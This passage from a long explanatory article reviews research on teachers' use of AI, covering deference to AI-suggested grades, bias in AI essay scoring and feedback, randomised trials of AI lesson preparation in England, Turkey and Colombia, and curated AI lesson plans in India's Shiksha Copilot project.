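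The experiment can't measure appropriate reliance, because every suggested grade was wrong. A teacher who distrusts and changes every grade would do well in this experiment but badly with a good AI tool.

### Which teachers deferred most

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label had a clear effect among teachers under 51 (0.463 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.442), humanities teachers (0.533) and those who rated their own technological skill highly (0.486). The effect was small and could have been zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, maths and science teachers, and those who rated their skill lower. The effect was 0.394 for men and 0.260 for women, a difference that chance could easily explain.

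Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told Monash that the people pushing AI forward in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, warning that the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in another doesn't show that the groups differ. Since 51 was the median age, an effect of 0.463 in the younger half and 0.300 overall would leave an effect of about 0.14 in the older half, which is small but not zero.

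The "low skill" label is also odd. Teachers rated their own skill with technology from −5 to 5, and the median was 4, so the lower half must include many who thought they were quite good with it. The question measured confidence, which doesn't always match competence. It would be no surprise if the more confident half deferred more, but that would be weak evidence about teachers who really understand how AI goes wrong.

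The effect didn't vary significantly with years of teaching. This is hard to reconcile with a real effect of age, because older teachers have mostly taught for longer. It also doesn't support the common expectation that beginners are the most likely to defer, but the sample was poorly suited to testing that. It included no trainees, and its teachers averaged 20 years of experience. Compared with Greek schoolteachers as a whole, they were older (49 on average, against 40) and more likely to have a PhD (8%, against about 2%).

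### Did a strict mark make the AI look competent?

After entering a mark, each teacher rated the first marker from −5 to 5 on ability, good intentions, fairness, responsibility, and how understandable its reasons were. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the AI label into a part that works through a particular belief and a part that doesn't. For ability, the first part is how much the AI label changed teachers' ratings of the marker's ability, multiplied by how much the gap grew with each extra point of rated ability.

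For harsh marks, teachers' beliefs about the marker's ability accounted for 0.218 points of the overall effect of 0.300, and their beliefs about its responsibility accounted for 0.143. Goulas and colleagues report these as 73% and 47% of the effect. The shares add up to more than 100% because each comes from a separate analysis that includes only one of the beliefs, and the beliefs overlap. A teacher who thinks a marker is able will tend to think it responsible too.

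Even individually, the shares look slightly too high. The two parts in the ability analysis, 0.218 and 0.124, add up to 0.342 rather than 0.300, perhaps because some teachers skipped the ratings. When each is measured against its own total, ability accounts for about 64% of the effect and responsibility for about 42%.

I'm more doubtful about Goulas and colleagues' explanation of these numbers. They write that the AI label was associated with higher perceived ability, which led teachers to leave the harsh mark alone. As Megalokonomou put it to Monash University, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." But they also report that teachers rated human markers as more able than algorithms in both versions. If the AI label lowered the ability ratings, the first of the two numbers is negative. The product can then be positive only if the second is negative too, which would mean,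 contrary to their explanation, that teachers who thought less of the marker's ability left more of its error in place.

In the other ratings, a strict mark doesn't seem to have raised the algorithm's standing. Teachers rated the algorithm about the same whether the mark was harsh or generous, but they rated a harsh human colleague lower than a generous one, so the gap between colleague and algorithm was narrower when the mark was harsh.

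This suggests a different explanation, though nobody has tested it. A teacher who believes a colleague has graded a child unfairly may feel indignant and correct the grade. Software doesn't provoke the same feeling, so she adjusts its mark only a little. If this is why the AI label matters, telling teachers how often AI is wrong might not help much.

Another explanation is possible because teachers rated the marker after grading. Someone who had just left a 5 in place may have called the marker capable in order to justify that decision. Goulas and colleagues sensibly put the ratings last to avoid influencing the grades, and they call the analysis suggestive. An experiment could settle the matter by giving different teachers different information about how accurate the AI had been.

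Nearly half of the Greek teachers used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, but on a scale from −5 to 5 their willingness to let it grade averaged −1.03, and they rated the ethics of doing so at −1.33. In Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou says, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The Munich trainees likewise rated ChatGPT's output poorly but used most of it unchanged. The Greek figures are averages, however, so the teachers who deferred to the AI may not be the ones who distrusted it.

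### How AI marks go wrong in practice

How much harm this does depends on how often AI marks are wrong and in which direction. In the largest comparison, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS, an American testing organisation, had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Experts had already scored the essays from 1 to 6 using the same scoring guide. FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* reports that the experts' average was 3.7 and GPT-4o's was 2.8. The Hechinger Report, which first published the article, adds that GPT-4o gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that the experts had scored as 5. These errors are large and too harsh, and the Greek teachers corrected less of a harsh error when the grade was labelled as AI's.

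The penalty was larger for Asian American pupils. Their average fell 1.1 points, from 4.3 to 3.2, while white, Black and Hispanic pupils lost about 0.9. GPT-4o hadn't been told anyone's race. The difference may have arisen because it hardly ever gave top marks. The experts awarded 732 sixes and GPT-4o awarded three. If a marker never goes above 5, every pupil who deserved a 6 loses a point and everyone else is unaffected, so the group with the best writers loses most. In this collection, that group was Asian Americans. The pupils' marks were too low whatever the cause, but comparing pupils with the same expert score would show whether there was a further penalty.

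Older scoring software sometimes erred the other way. FutureEd mentions an ETS system that inflated the scores of test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, perhaps because some had memorised tidy but off-topic paragraphs. A school therefore can't infer one tool's bias from another's. Later ETS research by Badola, Zhang and Li, *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, found that adding AI-written essays to the scoring data for under-represented groups can help reduce such bias in the software.

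In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) at the University of Georgia studied how a model reaches its marks. They gave Mixtral, an open model that is now long out of date, 100 answers to each of 12 middle-school science questions. Its marks matched the human ones 34.8% of the time without a marking guide and 50.4% of the time with a human-written guide. Guessing alone would have matched between a third and half of the time, because each question had only two or three possible levels and the answers were spread evenly among them.

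Mixtral often relied on keywords. In a University of Georgia article, Xiaoming Zhai gives the example of a pupil who mentions that the temperature rises. The model gives her credit for knowing that the particles are moving faster, though she never wrote that. A teacher would have to read the answer closely to notice that the mark was too generous.

Recent models agree with human markers much better, but their marks can still be too high or too low overall. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared marks from Anthropic's Claude Code with a human's on handwritten university exams. The totals had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean they rise and fall exactly together, but Claude Code gave 0.68 marks more on average, despite having detailed marking guides. The reported test statistic for the 20 exams implies that its mark would usually fall between 0.7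 below the human's and 2.1 above it. Whether that matters depends on how close a student is to a grade boundary. An earlier study, *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers*, found that GPT-4 ranked answers by quality as reliably as trained examiners did, though the evidence on the points it awarded was less certain. A school could easily correct a model that ranks the class correctly but scores it half a mark too high, provided someone measures the difference first.

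The gap between AI and human marks changes with the setup, so measuring it once isn't enough. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a finding of generous AI marking at university. But in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), the AI gave essays an average of 52.4, while human markers gave 66.3. A marking scheme raised the AI's average only to 53.6, but five sample scripts with their marks raised it to 64.0. The human markers had agreed poorly with one another about these essays, so the AI may have learned which marks are common without learning what makes an essay good. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues showed Mixtral marked answers, the marking rules it wrote became less like the human ones. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) also concludes that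 agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution.

The AI label made no clear difference to how teachers corrected overly generous marks. If today's tools are more often too generous, the label may therefore matter less than the Greek study's main result suggests. But teachers also corrected generous marks least.

Teachers catch some AI grading errors in real use. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, followed 19 teachers in Washington state as they tried an AI grading platform in their classes. A marine biology teacher noticed that it had scored some pupils out of 20 and others out of 10, though she had set the total at 10. An engineering teacher found that it took points off for things that weren't in the marking guide. In a survey that 13 of the teachers answered, 57% found the feedback clear and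 useful, while 18% called it incorrect or misleading. Teachers mostly liked the written comments but distrusted the scores.

Encouragingly, the teachers noticed the errors, but a score out of the wrong total is much easier to spot than a 6 that should have been a 7. These teachers also met weekly with the researchers to discuss the platform, so they had more reason than most to look for faults.

### Feedback that changed with the pupil's race

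Written comments can be unfair even when the mark is right. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two of Meta's Llama models, all now superseded) comment on the same 600 essays by eighth-graders. Half the essays argued about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-shaped landform on Mars is natural. The researchers requested feedback on each essay several times, changing only a sentence about the pupil, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White". They looked for words that appeared significantly more often in one set of comments than in the other.

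Comments for pupils described as Black had more praise and more words like "powerful" and "systemic", and fewer like "evidence", "claim" and "unclear". Comments for pupils described as Hispanic focused on correct English, while pupils described as white got more advice about argument and evidence. GPT-4o advised one pupil described as Asian to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". The same essay could therefore bring one pupil praise and another advice that would improve the next draft. Tan and colleagues call the pattern for Black pupils feedback withholding, and cite research showing that teachers do it too, partly for fear of seeming racist.

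The 20 words most typical of the "Black" condition made up about 1% of the words counted in comments written with no information about the pupil. Describing the pupil as Black added 1.9 percentage points, nearly tripling the share. The researchers had picked those words because they were more common in the "Black" comments, so an increase was guaranteed and only its size is informative. Nobody rated the comments for quality or gave them to pupils, so the study shows that the feedback differed in a stereotyped way but not how much worse it was.

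As with the behaviour plans, a teacher who sees only one comment, such as "Your personal story is powerful!", has no reason to change it. She can protect her pupils fairly well by not telling the tool their race, since the effects were smaller and less consistent when the researchers gave the models only names that suggest a race. Leaving out information is harder when a platform fills in pupils' records automatically, or when a teacher has a good reason to mention that a child is learning English. When told a pupil was learning English, the models commented more on spelling and grammar and less on the argument.

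Human marking can also be biased. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites a large body of evidence that teachers' marks show racial and gender bias, as well as a halo effect, in which a pupil's earlier work influences the marking of the next piece. An AI tool that doesn't know who wrote an essay could in principle be fairer than the pupil's own teacher. The Greek experiment doesn't show whether a teacher working with AI is fairer than either alone, because its pupils had no names.

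### Two follow-up trials

Two registered trials address some of these gaps. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to have about 1,500 teachers mark several short pieces of work with no suggestion, an AI mark, or an AI mark with some context and a one-sentence reason. The group without a suggestion would show how much of the error is anchoring. Some of the AI marks would be right, so the trial could detect teachers who reject good advice as well as those who accept bad advice. The reasons might help teachers check a mark, for example by looking for a unit the AI says is missing, but a fluent reason might also make a wrong mark more convincing.

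Data collection was due to end by January 2026. The registry entry still lists the trial as in development and gives no results.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, describe a larger trial with 3,000 teachers, each marking one real pupil's handwritten answers. The researchers vary the name on the script at random. A third of the teachers mark alone, a third can consult an ordinary chatbot, and a third can consult an assistant set up to be either fair or harsh. This is closer to normal use than a printed 5 out of 10, since the teacher has to ask the assistant and can argue with it. The trial should show whether a harsh assistant lowers marks and whether a fair one narrows any gap in marks between scripts with different names. Detecting a narrower gap takes many teachers, and only 500 will have the fair assistant, so the trial could miss a small improvement.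 It was due to finish in July 2026, and its entry has no results either.

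## Two school trials of AI lesson preparation, in England and Turkey

Most teachers who use AI use it to prepare lessons rather than to mark. Its effect on pupils is harder to trace in preparation than in marking, because a teacher has to approve a worksheet and use it in a lesson before pupils can learn from it. In two large randomised trials of AI lesson preparation, researchers in England measured how long teachers spent preparing lessons, while researchers in Turkey measured how pupils felt about their courses and how they did in exams.

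### Science teachers in England save 25 minutes a week

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in English schools, commissioned the English trial from the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER). *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports on 259 teachers in 68 schools who taught science to pupils aged 11 to 13. The trial ran for ten weeks in the summer term of 2024. NFER randomised whole schools because science teachers in the same school often plan together, and a teacher who had agreed to avoid ChatGPT might otherwise have used a quiz that a colleague had made with it.

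Half the schools used ChatGPT 3.5, the free version at the time. Their teachers got an online guide to six uses, such as writing practice questions and adapting existing materials, with a warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes. NFER asked the other half to use no generative AI for these lessons.

In weeks six to ten, the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing the lessons, compared with 81.5 minutes in the other group. That is 25.3 minutes (31%) less, which would add up to about 16 hours over a 38-week school year if it lasted. EEF's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* gives this result a "high" security rating, meaning the charity has a lot of confidence in it.

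The teachers recorded their times in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in. In their plan for the trial, Roy, Aston and colleagues expected the volunteers to be keener on ChatGPT than most teachers, and warned that those who had to go without it might feel demoralised. Teachers who were keen on ChatGPT may have underestimated the time they spent working with it.

The diary figures are also rather rough. Before the trial, teachers had reported about two hours of preparation a week, but in the diaries even the group without AI reported nearly 40 minutes less. The season and the wording may each explain some of the drop. The diary question was about preparation for that week's lessons, while the earlier survey question was about preparation done during a week. Both groups filled in the same diary, so this shouldn't bias the comparison.

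### A large saving from a little use

The saving of 25 minutes a week looks too big for how little the teachers used ChatGPT. According to NFER's *Teacher Choices Trial Summaries*, they used it for about a third of their lessons, usually for one activity in each, most often a set of questions or a quiz. If those lessons took a third of the preparation time, or about 27 minutes a week, a teacher who saved 25 minutes would have spent only about two minutes preparing them.

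The most likely explanation is that the teachers used ChatGPT where preparation would have taken longest. Many science departments have slides and worksheets ready for most topics. A teacher who has a lesson ready for Monday but not for Friday will use ChatGPT for Friday's, and can save a lot of time in a single evening. Poet and Aston say in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that teachers treated it as one more tool and kept using their established sources. Some of the gap may also come from how the two groups filled in their diaries.

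This selectiveness is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the teachers checked what ChatGPT produced. They rarely refined their prompts after a first answer, and only about half found it easy to review the output. Those who adapted texts successfully usually specified a reading age, because ChatGPT's normal style was too dense for many of their pupils. The teachers also used ChatGPT less as the weeks went by, partly because many of their lessons were already prepared and partly because the free version couldn't make diagrams.

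Teachers who were less confident in their science knowledge saved more time than the others. Poet and Aston point out that checking may be a bigger job for these teachers. They may have saved more time because unfamiliar topics take longer to plan, which leaves more time to save, or because they checked less, not knowing what to look for. The diaries can't show which, because both would reduce the time recorded. Almost all the teachers were science specialists, with nine years' experience on average, so the trial also provides little evidence about beginners.

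A newer trial found a similar time saving with a different tool. EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports on a trial in autumn 2025 involving 464 teachers of seven- to eleven-year-olds in 108 schools. Some of them used Aila, a lesson-planning assistant made by the Oak National Academy. Teachers in the Aila group spent two and a half hours a week on preparation, compared with three hours and 19 minutes in the comparison group, which could use any AI tool except Aila. NFER's *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila* (2026) presents the trial as an evaluation of teachers' workload.

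Here too, new teachers and those less sure of their subject were more likely to save time, and use declined over the ten weeks. About a fifth of the Aila group never used it. Fewer than one in five teachers thought it had meaningfully influenced their teaching.

Time saved on preparation doesn't always shorten the working week. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) reports a survey in which half of teachers said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said they worked fewer hours, and one in ten said AI had added to their work. In the ChatGPT trial, some teachers spent the time they saved on marking, administration or more planning. The extra marking might benefit pupils, but nobody has measured whether it does.

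### What the blind panel could detect

Teachers might have saved time by handing out worse materials, so NFER collected some and asked science teachers who did not know the trial's purpose to rank them. NFER planned to have five experienced teachers or leaders rank 40 sets of lesson materials from best to worst. The teachers who ranked them found no evidence of a difference in quality between the groups.

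A panel like this, comparing 20 sets from each group, would have an 80% chance of detecting a large gap of about 0.9 standard deviations, but would often miss smaller ones. NFER also received fewer materials than it had hoped for. In its press release for the trial, *Teachers using ChatGPT*, EEF calls the finding promising but advises treating it with caution.

The bigger problem is that teachers chose which materials to send, and NFER thinks they probably sent their best work. That would tend to hide over-reliance, because a teacher who prints a quiz without reading it is unlikely to pick that quiz for a panel of colleagues. The ChatGPT group also used ChatGPT for only a third of its lessons, so some of its materials may have contained nothing written by ChatGPT.

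NFER considered testing the pupils but measured time and materials instead, because a test would have needed too many schools. Its first calculations suggested that 156 schools would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on a standard science test. But only about a third of such a test would cover what pupils had studied that term, so an effect of 0.2 on the relevant questions would be about 0.07 on the whole test. The number of schools needed rises with the square of the precision required, so detecting an effect of 0.07 would take roughly eight times as many schools, or more than 1,200.

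### Turkish pupils became slightly less motivated

Sungu, Lira and Duckworth did measure pupils' results in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft released in June 2026. Their ten-week trial in spring 2025 involved 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils in a private chain of 14 middle and high schools in Turkey. According to publicanpolicy, they randomised 85 subject departments because teachers in the same department often share materials.

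Some departments carried on as usual. Teachers in the others got an hour's training and a tool built on GPT-4o. The tool drew on a database of official curriculum material and had ready-made options for tasks such as homework, exams and feedback.

The data include more than 14,000 student-course pairs, or about five courses per student. A student could therefore have a history teacher with the tool and a maths teacher without it, which helps keep differences between schools from distorting the results.

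Students rated courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important when their teachers had the tool. Overall, intrinsic motivation, or interest in a subject for its own sake, fell by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Confidence also fell on average, though Kirschner notes in *Efficient ≠ Good* that this result was less certain. Average exam results didn't change significantly.

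The researchers measured motivation only at the end, so they can't rule out that the groups started with different levels of it, as they may have in Shanghai. Significance tests allow for chance differences like this, but a questionnaire at the start would have reduced their influence on the result.

A fall of 0.11 standard deviations is too small for a teacher to notice in her own classes, and she could miss it every year. The average motivation of a class of 25 would vary by about 0.2 standard deviations, nearly twice as much, just from which students were in it.

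This may be why the teachers' beliefs about whether AI helps or harms learning didn't change on average. Those who had used AI more before the trial became more pessimistic, while those who had used it less became more optimistic. Sungu and colleagues suggest that the initial awe wears off as teachers become aware of side effects. Motivation also fell more among the students of the heavier users, so those teachers may have noticed real side effects. But heavy users probably started with unusually high opinions of AI, and extreme opinions tend to move towards the average when researchers ask again. Comparing these teachers with equally heavy users in the control group would show how much of the change came from the tool.

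One group of teachers with the tool also got weekly e-mails showing how much they had used it and encouraging them to keep going. The researchers chose this group at random, so it could provide better evidence about heavy use than comparing teachers who chose to use AI a lot with those who didn't. The draft's abstract gives an effect for having the tool but doesn't give a separate one for the e-mails. The e-mails encouraged teachers to use the tool more often but didn't encourage them to check its output more carefully.

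### Which teachers counted as weaker

Kirschner reports that among teachers whose classes had lower marks before the trial, students' exam results fell by 0.129 standard deviations and their confidence by 0.183. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) cites a review of more than 700 randomised evaluations of education programmes in which the average effect was about 0.10. The fall in exam results was therefore slightly larger than a typical programme's gain. Students whose teachers had higher-scoring classes before the trial showed no reliable harm and may have benefited a little.

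Barshay (2026) points out in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* that the exams were standardised and came from outside the schools, so the teachers' grading habits can't explain the fall.

"Weaker" here only means that a teacher's classes scored lower than those of other teachers in the same department. The study had 193 teachers in 85 departments, a little over two per department, and in a department of two, one teacher always comes out as the weaker, even if both are excellent. A maths teacher may also look weak, however well she teaches, because the school gives her the struggling students. The finding may then be about those students, who perhaps lose more when the material doesn't quite fit them.

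Exam scores were bunched near the top, which makes the comparison between stronger and weaker teachers harder to interpret. The exam can't detect an effect of AI on a student who would get full marks with or without it, and strong classes have more of these students. If the tool had done the same small damage in every class, the exam might have detected it only in the weaker ones. The apparent gap between stronger and weaker teachers could therefore be partly a result of an easy exam. The bunching also makes the unchanged average less reassuring.

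### The "crutch" explanation

Sungu told Barshay that teachers "might be using AI as a crutch", handing over the work and so lowering the quality of their teaching. The idea comes from research on students. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Sungu, Ge and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school maths students access to AI tutors, one of which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. In Sungu's summary, students use AI as an answer machine, which harms their learning.

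The comparison with teachers is inexact. A student who gets the answers from ChatGPT misses the practice the exercise was meant to provide. A maths teacher already knows how to solve the equations, and her students still have to do the worksheet even if ChatGPT wrote it.

Kirschner argues that preparing lessons is how teachers think through the content and the students they are about to teach. A teacher who writes her own exercises on fractions has to anticipate mistakes, such as pupils adding the denominators. If she uses a set generated by AI, she may teach the lesson without having thought about those mistakes. This could harm her teaching even if every exercise is correct and suitable, in which case checking the worksheet for errors wouldn't help.

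The best evidence for the crutch explanation comes from records of how teachers used the tool. They used about two-thirds of their conversations to produce materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams. Only 16% were about things like misconceptions or adapting work for different students. The median conversation had two prompts. In a passage that Kirschner quotes, the researchers conclude that teachers "typically accepted AI-generated outputs with minimal iteration".

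The records don't establish that conclusion, because teachers could have edited the output outside the tool. The English teachers also rarely refined their prompts, and the panel in their trial found no drop in quality, although it could have missed a modest one.

The researchers neither observed lessons nor analysed the AI materials that teachers used, so they don't know whether the worksheets were bad, whether teachers edited them, or whether students received them. They infer over-reliance because it would explain the short conversations and the worse results in weaker teachers' classes. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat AI output as a first draft while weaker ones use it as it is. That is plausible, but nobody in this trial compared the drafts with what teachers handed out. In Munich, where researchers saw both, trainees left most of the AI tasks unedited, but they also wrote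 flawed tasks without AI.

Several other explanations fit the results about as well. Sungu also suggests that teachers who use AI material lose their personal voice, so that lessons become more uniform and a bit more boring. This can happen even when a teacher avoids every error. Students may also have recognised the AI style and concluded that their teacher hadn't made an effort. Or teachers may have set more worksheets because they had become easy to make.

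The results may partly reflect this particular tool. Teachers in the control group could use any other AI, so the trial compares this tool with whatever teachers would otherwise have done. In the version of Barshay's column that FutureEd published as *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, Sungu says the results may therefore understate the risks. That would be right if other AI tools do similar harm, because the control group would then have experienced some of it too.

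The fall in motivation was larger among teachers who already used AI a lot, which makes this less clear. If AI material in general puts students off, the tool should have made the least difference in this group, because similar teachers in the control group were free to go on using AI. Perhaps the tool led heavy users to use AI even more, or perhaps it wrote duller material than the chatbots they would have chosen. In the second case, the trial may have found a fault in one tool rather than in teachers' reliance on AI.

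The crutch explanation would be much stronger if students did worse where teachers had changed the AI draft least, and if experts judged those drafts to be poor. The researchers already have records of what teachers asked for, but they would also need to know what the teachers gave their students.

Sungu has found in his own teaching that checking and correcting AI material can take up all the time it saves. He uses AI to make games and polls for his university classes, and says the first version "just looks great" until he goes through it and finds examples and numbers that don't make sense. By the time he has fixed them, he has spent as long as he would have without AI.

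### Why the two trials don't contradict each other

| | England | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 259 science teachers in 68 state schools | 193 teachers in 14 private schools |
| Length | Ten weeks, summer 2024 | Ten weeks, spring 2025 |
| Tool | Free ChatGPT 3.5 | GPT-4o tool fitted to the national curriculum |
| Guidance | Online guide, with a warning to check the output | One hour's training, plus usage reminders for some |
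| Control group | Asked to use no generative AI | Free to use other AI |
| Main outcomes | Preparation time; quality of a sample of materials | Students' motivation, confidence and exam results |
| Result | 31% less time; no difference in quality found | Motivation down 0.11 standard deviations; average exam results unchanged |

De Bruyckere (2026) compares the two trials in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?* and concludes that what benefits teachers doesn't automatically benefit students. He also considers the Turkish trial's design much stronger than that of most studies of AI in education.

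Both results can be true. NFER didn't measure pupils' motivation, so the English pupils may have become slightly bored without the researchers finding out. A fall of 0.11 standard deviations could also occur even if a panel can't tell the materials apart, because the panel saw the worksheets and not the lessons. If Kirschner is right about preparation, the two results may even have the same cause, since a teacher who doesn't write a quiz saves half an hour but also knows the quiz less well.

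The English trial had the better result, but the two trials differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the English guide. The guide included an instruction to check ChatGPT's output, and teachers who knew the guide well and used ChatGPT for more lessons saved more time. The English teachers also used ChatGPT for only a small part of their teaching, which may have limited any harm.

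EEF's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes a planned trial in English colleges that will randomise subject departments teaching 16- to 19-year-olds. From February 2027, some departments will get short guidance on using Microsoft's AI assistant, and the rest will carry on as usual, including with any AI they already use. The researchers plan to collect diaries and lesson materials and to observe some lessons. They don't list student test results among their measures, so the trial may show whether guidance improves lessons but not whether students learn more from them.

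### Trials in which students did as well or better

The closest comparison with the Turkish trial is in Bogotá, where Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales are testing ShaIA, a lesson-planning platform, with maths teachers in low-income public schools. On the platform, teachers describe their class by choosing 10 to 15 factors from a list of 35, then choose teaching strategies to match. Three months after the first tests, pupils in schools with ShaIA were about 0.2 standard deviations ahead in maths.

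This result is preliminary and weaker than it sounds. It comes from 29 of the trial's 158 schools, and the researchers didn't choose them at random. Some schools had turned the platform down, and control schools replaced a few of them. When the researchers keep only schools from groups in which the original random assignment held, 20 are left and the lead shrinks to between 0.06 and 0.13, which could easily be chance. The abstract's upper figure of 0.4 rests on very few schools, and the researchers treat it as an upper bound.

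If the gain is real, the training may have contributed more to it than the platform did. The programme included a kick-off session, three workshops, four visits to each school and three webinars, and teachers attended half of the training on average. This support accounted for about three-quarters of the roughly $1,100 cost per teacher, and the software for the rest. About three-quarters of teachers used the platform at least once, and those who did used it about nine times, which seems very little to produce such a gain. The Turkish teachers had one hour of training, which may be why the results differ, but the schools, subjects and tools also differ. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales planned a final round of tests for the end of the 2026 school year.

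*An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) describes a much smaller experiment, in which one group of students had lessons planned entirely by ChatGPT and another had lessons planned by teachers. The two groups' scores on a 25-question test didn't differ significantly (t = 0.851, p = .400), and the paper concludes that the ChatGPT plans were at least as effective. But those t and p values together imply only about 40 students. With 20 in each group, the gap between them would be about 0.27 standard deviations, with a margin of error of more than 0.6 either way. The result therefore can't rule out that the ChatGPT plans were clearly worse than the teachers', or clearly better.

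A British trial gives better evidence that people can approve most AI output without harming students. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) had expert tutors supervise an AI maths tutor in written chats with 165 students at five secondary schools. The AI drafted each message, and the tutor revised it as needed before sending it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts after changing at most a character or two. On every measure, the students did at least as well as those who chatted with a human tutor.

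This is almost the same share that the Munich trainees left unchanged, but here it looks like appropriate reliance, because the students did well. The conditions were easier, though. Google had tuned the model for teaching, expert tutors read each message before a real student saw it, and a few sentences are much quicker to check than a lesson plan. The trial was small, and the model's makers helped run it.

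The best result so far at universities comes from letting instructors design the AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports on 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers encouraged instructors to design whatever AI they thought would best help their students, and learning improved, as measured by supervised, in-person exams. Engagement and satisfaction did not change, whereas in the Turkish trial motivation fell and average exam results stayed the same.

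Designing an AI tool for a course takes more thought than asking for a worksheet, so this result fits the idea that AI does less harm when the teacher has to think. But the lecturers were building something for their students rather than just using AI to prepare their own lessons, so the trial is only indirect evidence about schoolteachers who get homework exercises from a chatbot.

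## Tools that keep the teacher in the work: Shiksha Copilot and others

Designers of AI tools for schoolteachers can also choose which steps require human thought. In an Indian project, subject specialists correct AI lesson plans before teachers see them. In an American study, maths teachers steered ChatGPT one prompt at a time. Both are forms of human oversight, in which a person reviews the AI's output and can change or reject it. With an Australian tool, the trainee writes the plan instead and the AI comments on it.

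### How a Shiksha Copilot plan reaches a teacher

Karnataka's school education minister launched Shiksha Copilot in October 2024 (The Hindu, *Karnataka launches AI-powered digital assistant for teachers*, 2024). It is a joint project of Microsoft Research India and the Sikshana Foundation, which works with the state's public schools. In *Shiksha Copilot* (2025), Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues followed 1,043 teachers in 757 schools who used the tool between December 2024 and March 2025. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft Research, so they were partly evaluating their own organisation's tool.

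Karnataka requires teachers to submit written lesson plans with the same five stages as the Shanghai template. Teachers said each plan used to take 45 to 90 minutes, and many wrote them by hand. One who had taught English for 18 years said teachers submit the same plans every year "just for records".

GPT-4o starts each Shiksha Copilot lesson plan by drafting learning objectives for one topic. A curator with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject corrects the list and adds to it. The software then searches the state textbook for relevant passages, much as the Ghanaian planners do, and writes an English lesson plan from the passages and the corrected objectives. The plan comes in blocks, such as an activity or a set of questions, and the curator rates and fixes each one. A separate model translates the plan into Kannada, the state's main language, and a Kannada-medium curator corrects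 the translation. Teachers open the approved plan, usually on a phone, and make their own copy to edit.

The project had 23 curators, 15 for English and 8 for Kannada. They were a mix of experienced teachers and student educators.

### What the curators changed

The curators thought the AI's objectives were often superficial and edited them heavily. For a tenth-grade topic on the reflection of light, the AI listed three: understand reflection, explain its laws, and describe how light behaves on polished surfaces. The curator's version had seven, including the image in a flat mirror and the difference between concave and convex mirrors. Correcting a short list is much quicker than rebuilding a finished plan, and without this correction the lesson might have left out curved mirrors, much as the American civics plans left out the Disabilities Act.

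Other teachers also seem to keep control of the objectives. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), nine teachers accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but none accepted an AI draft of the objectives. However, the researchers had asked about using AI to format objectives, which may have led teachers to answer narrowly.

Once the objectives were right, the curators changed only 314 of the 7,744 English blocks (4.1%), and about 70% of those changes were to formatting. They changed the content of some 92 blocks, or about one for every ten plans. Multiple-choice questions needed the most attention because the answer options were often wrong.

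The Kannada was much worse. Curators edited 94.4% of the blocks in 26 translated plans, nearly always to fix the language. The translation model had rendered "symmetry" as "uniformity" and left some phrases half in English, such as "oxygen cakra" for the oxygen cycle. A newer model would probably translate better, but the edits show why a second reader is useful in a language that AI handles badly. Without one, Kannada-speaking pupils would have received these plans uncorrected.

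### Mistakes in an approved plan

Dennison and colleagues take the low edit rate in English as a sign that the AI's content was reliable. It could equally mean that the curators weren't checking carefully. One curator changed nothing and another changed a sixth of the blocks, and the researchers found that the edit rate depended far more on the curator than on the subject. Each plan had only one curator, so there is no count of the errors that curators missed.

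The researchers print one approved plan in full, the tenth-grade lesson on reflection, and it contains at least four mistakes.

One multiple-choice question asks which is not a use of convex mirrors: car side mirrors, telescopes that gather light, security mirrors, or shaving mirrors that enlarge the face. Convex mirrors spread light out and make things look smaller, so the telescope and the shaving mirror are both correct answers, and a pupil who understands the topic has to guess which one is in the answer key.

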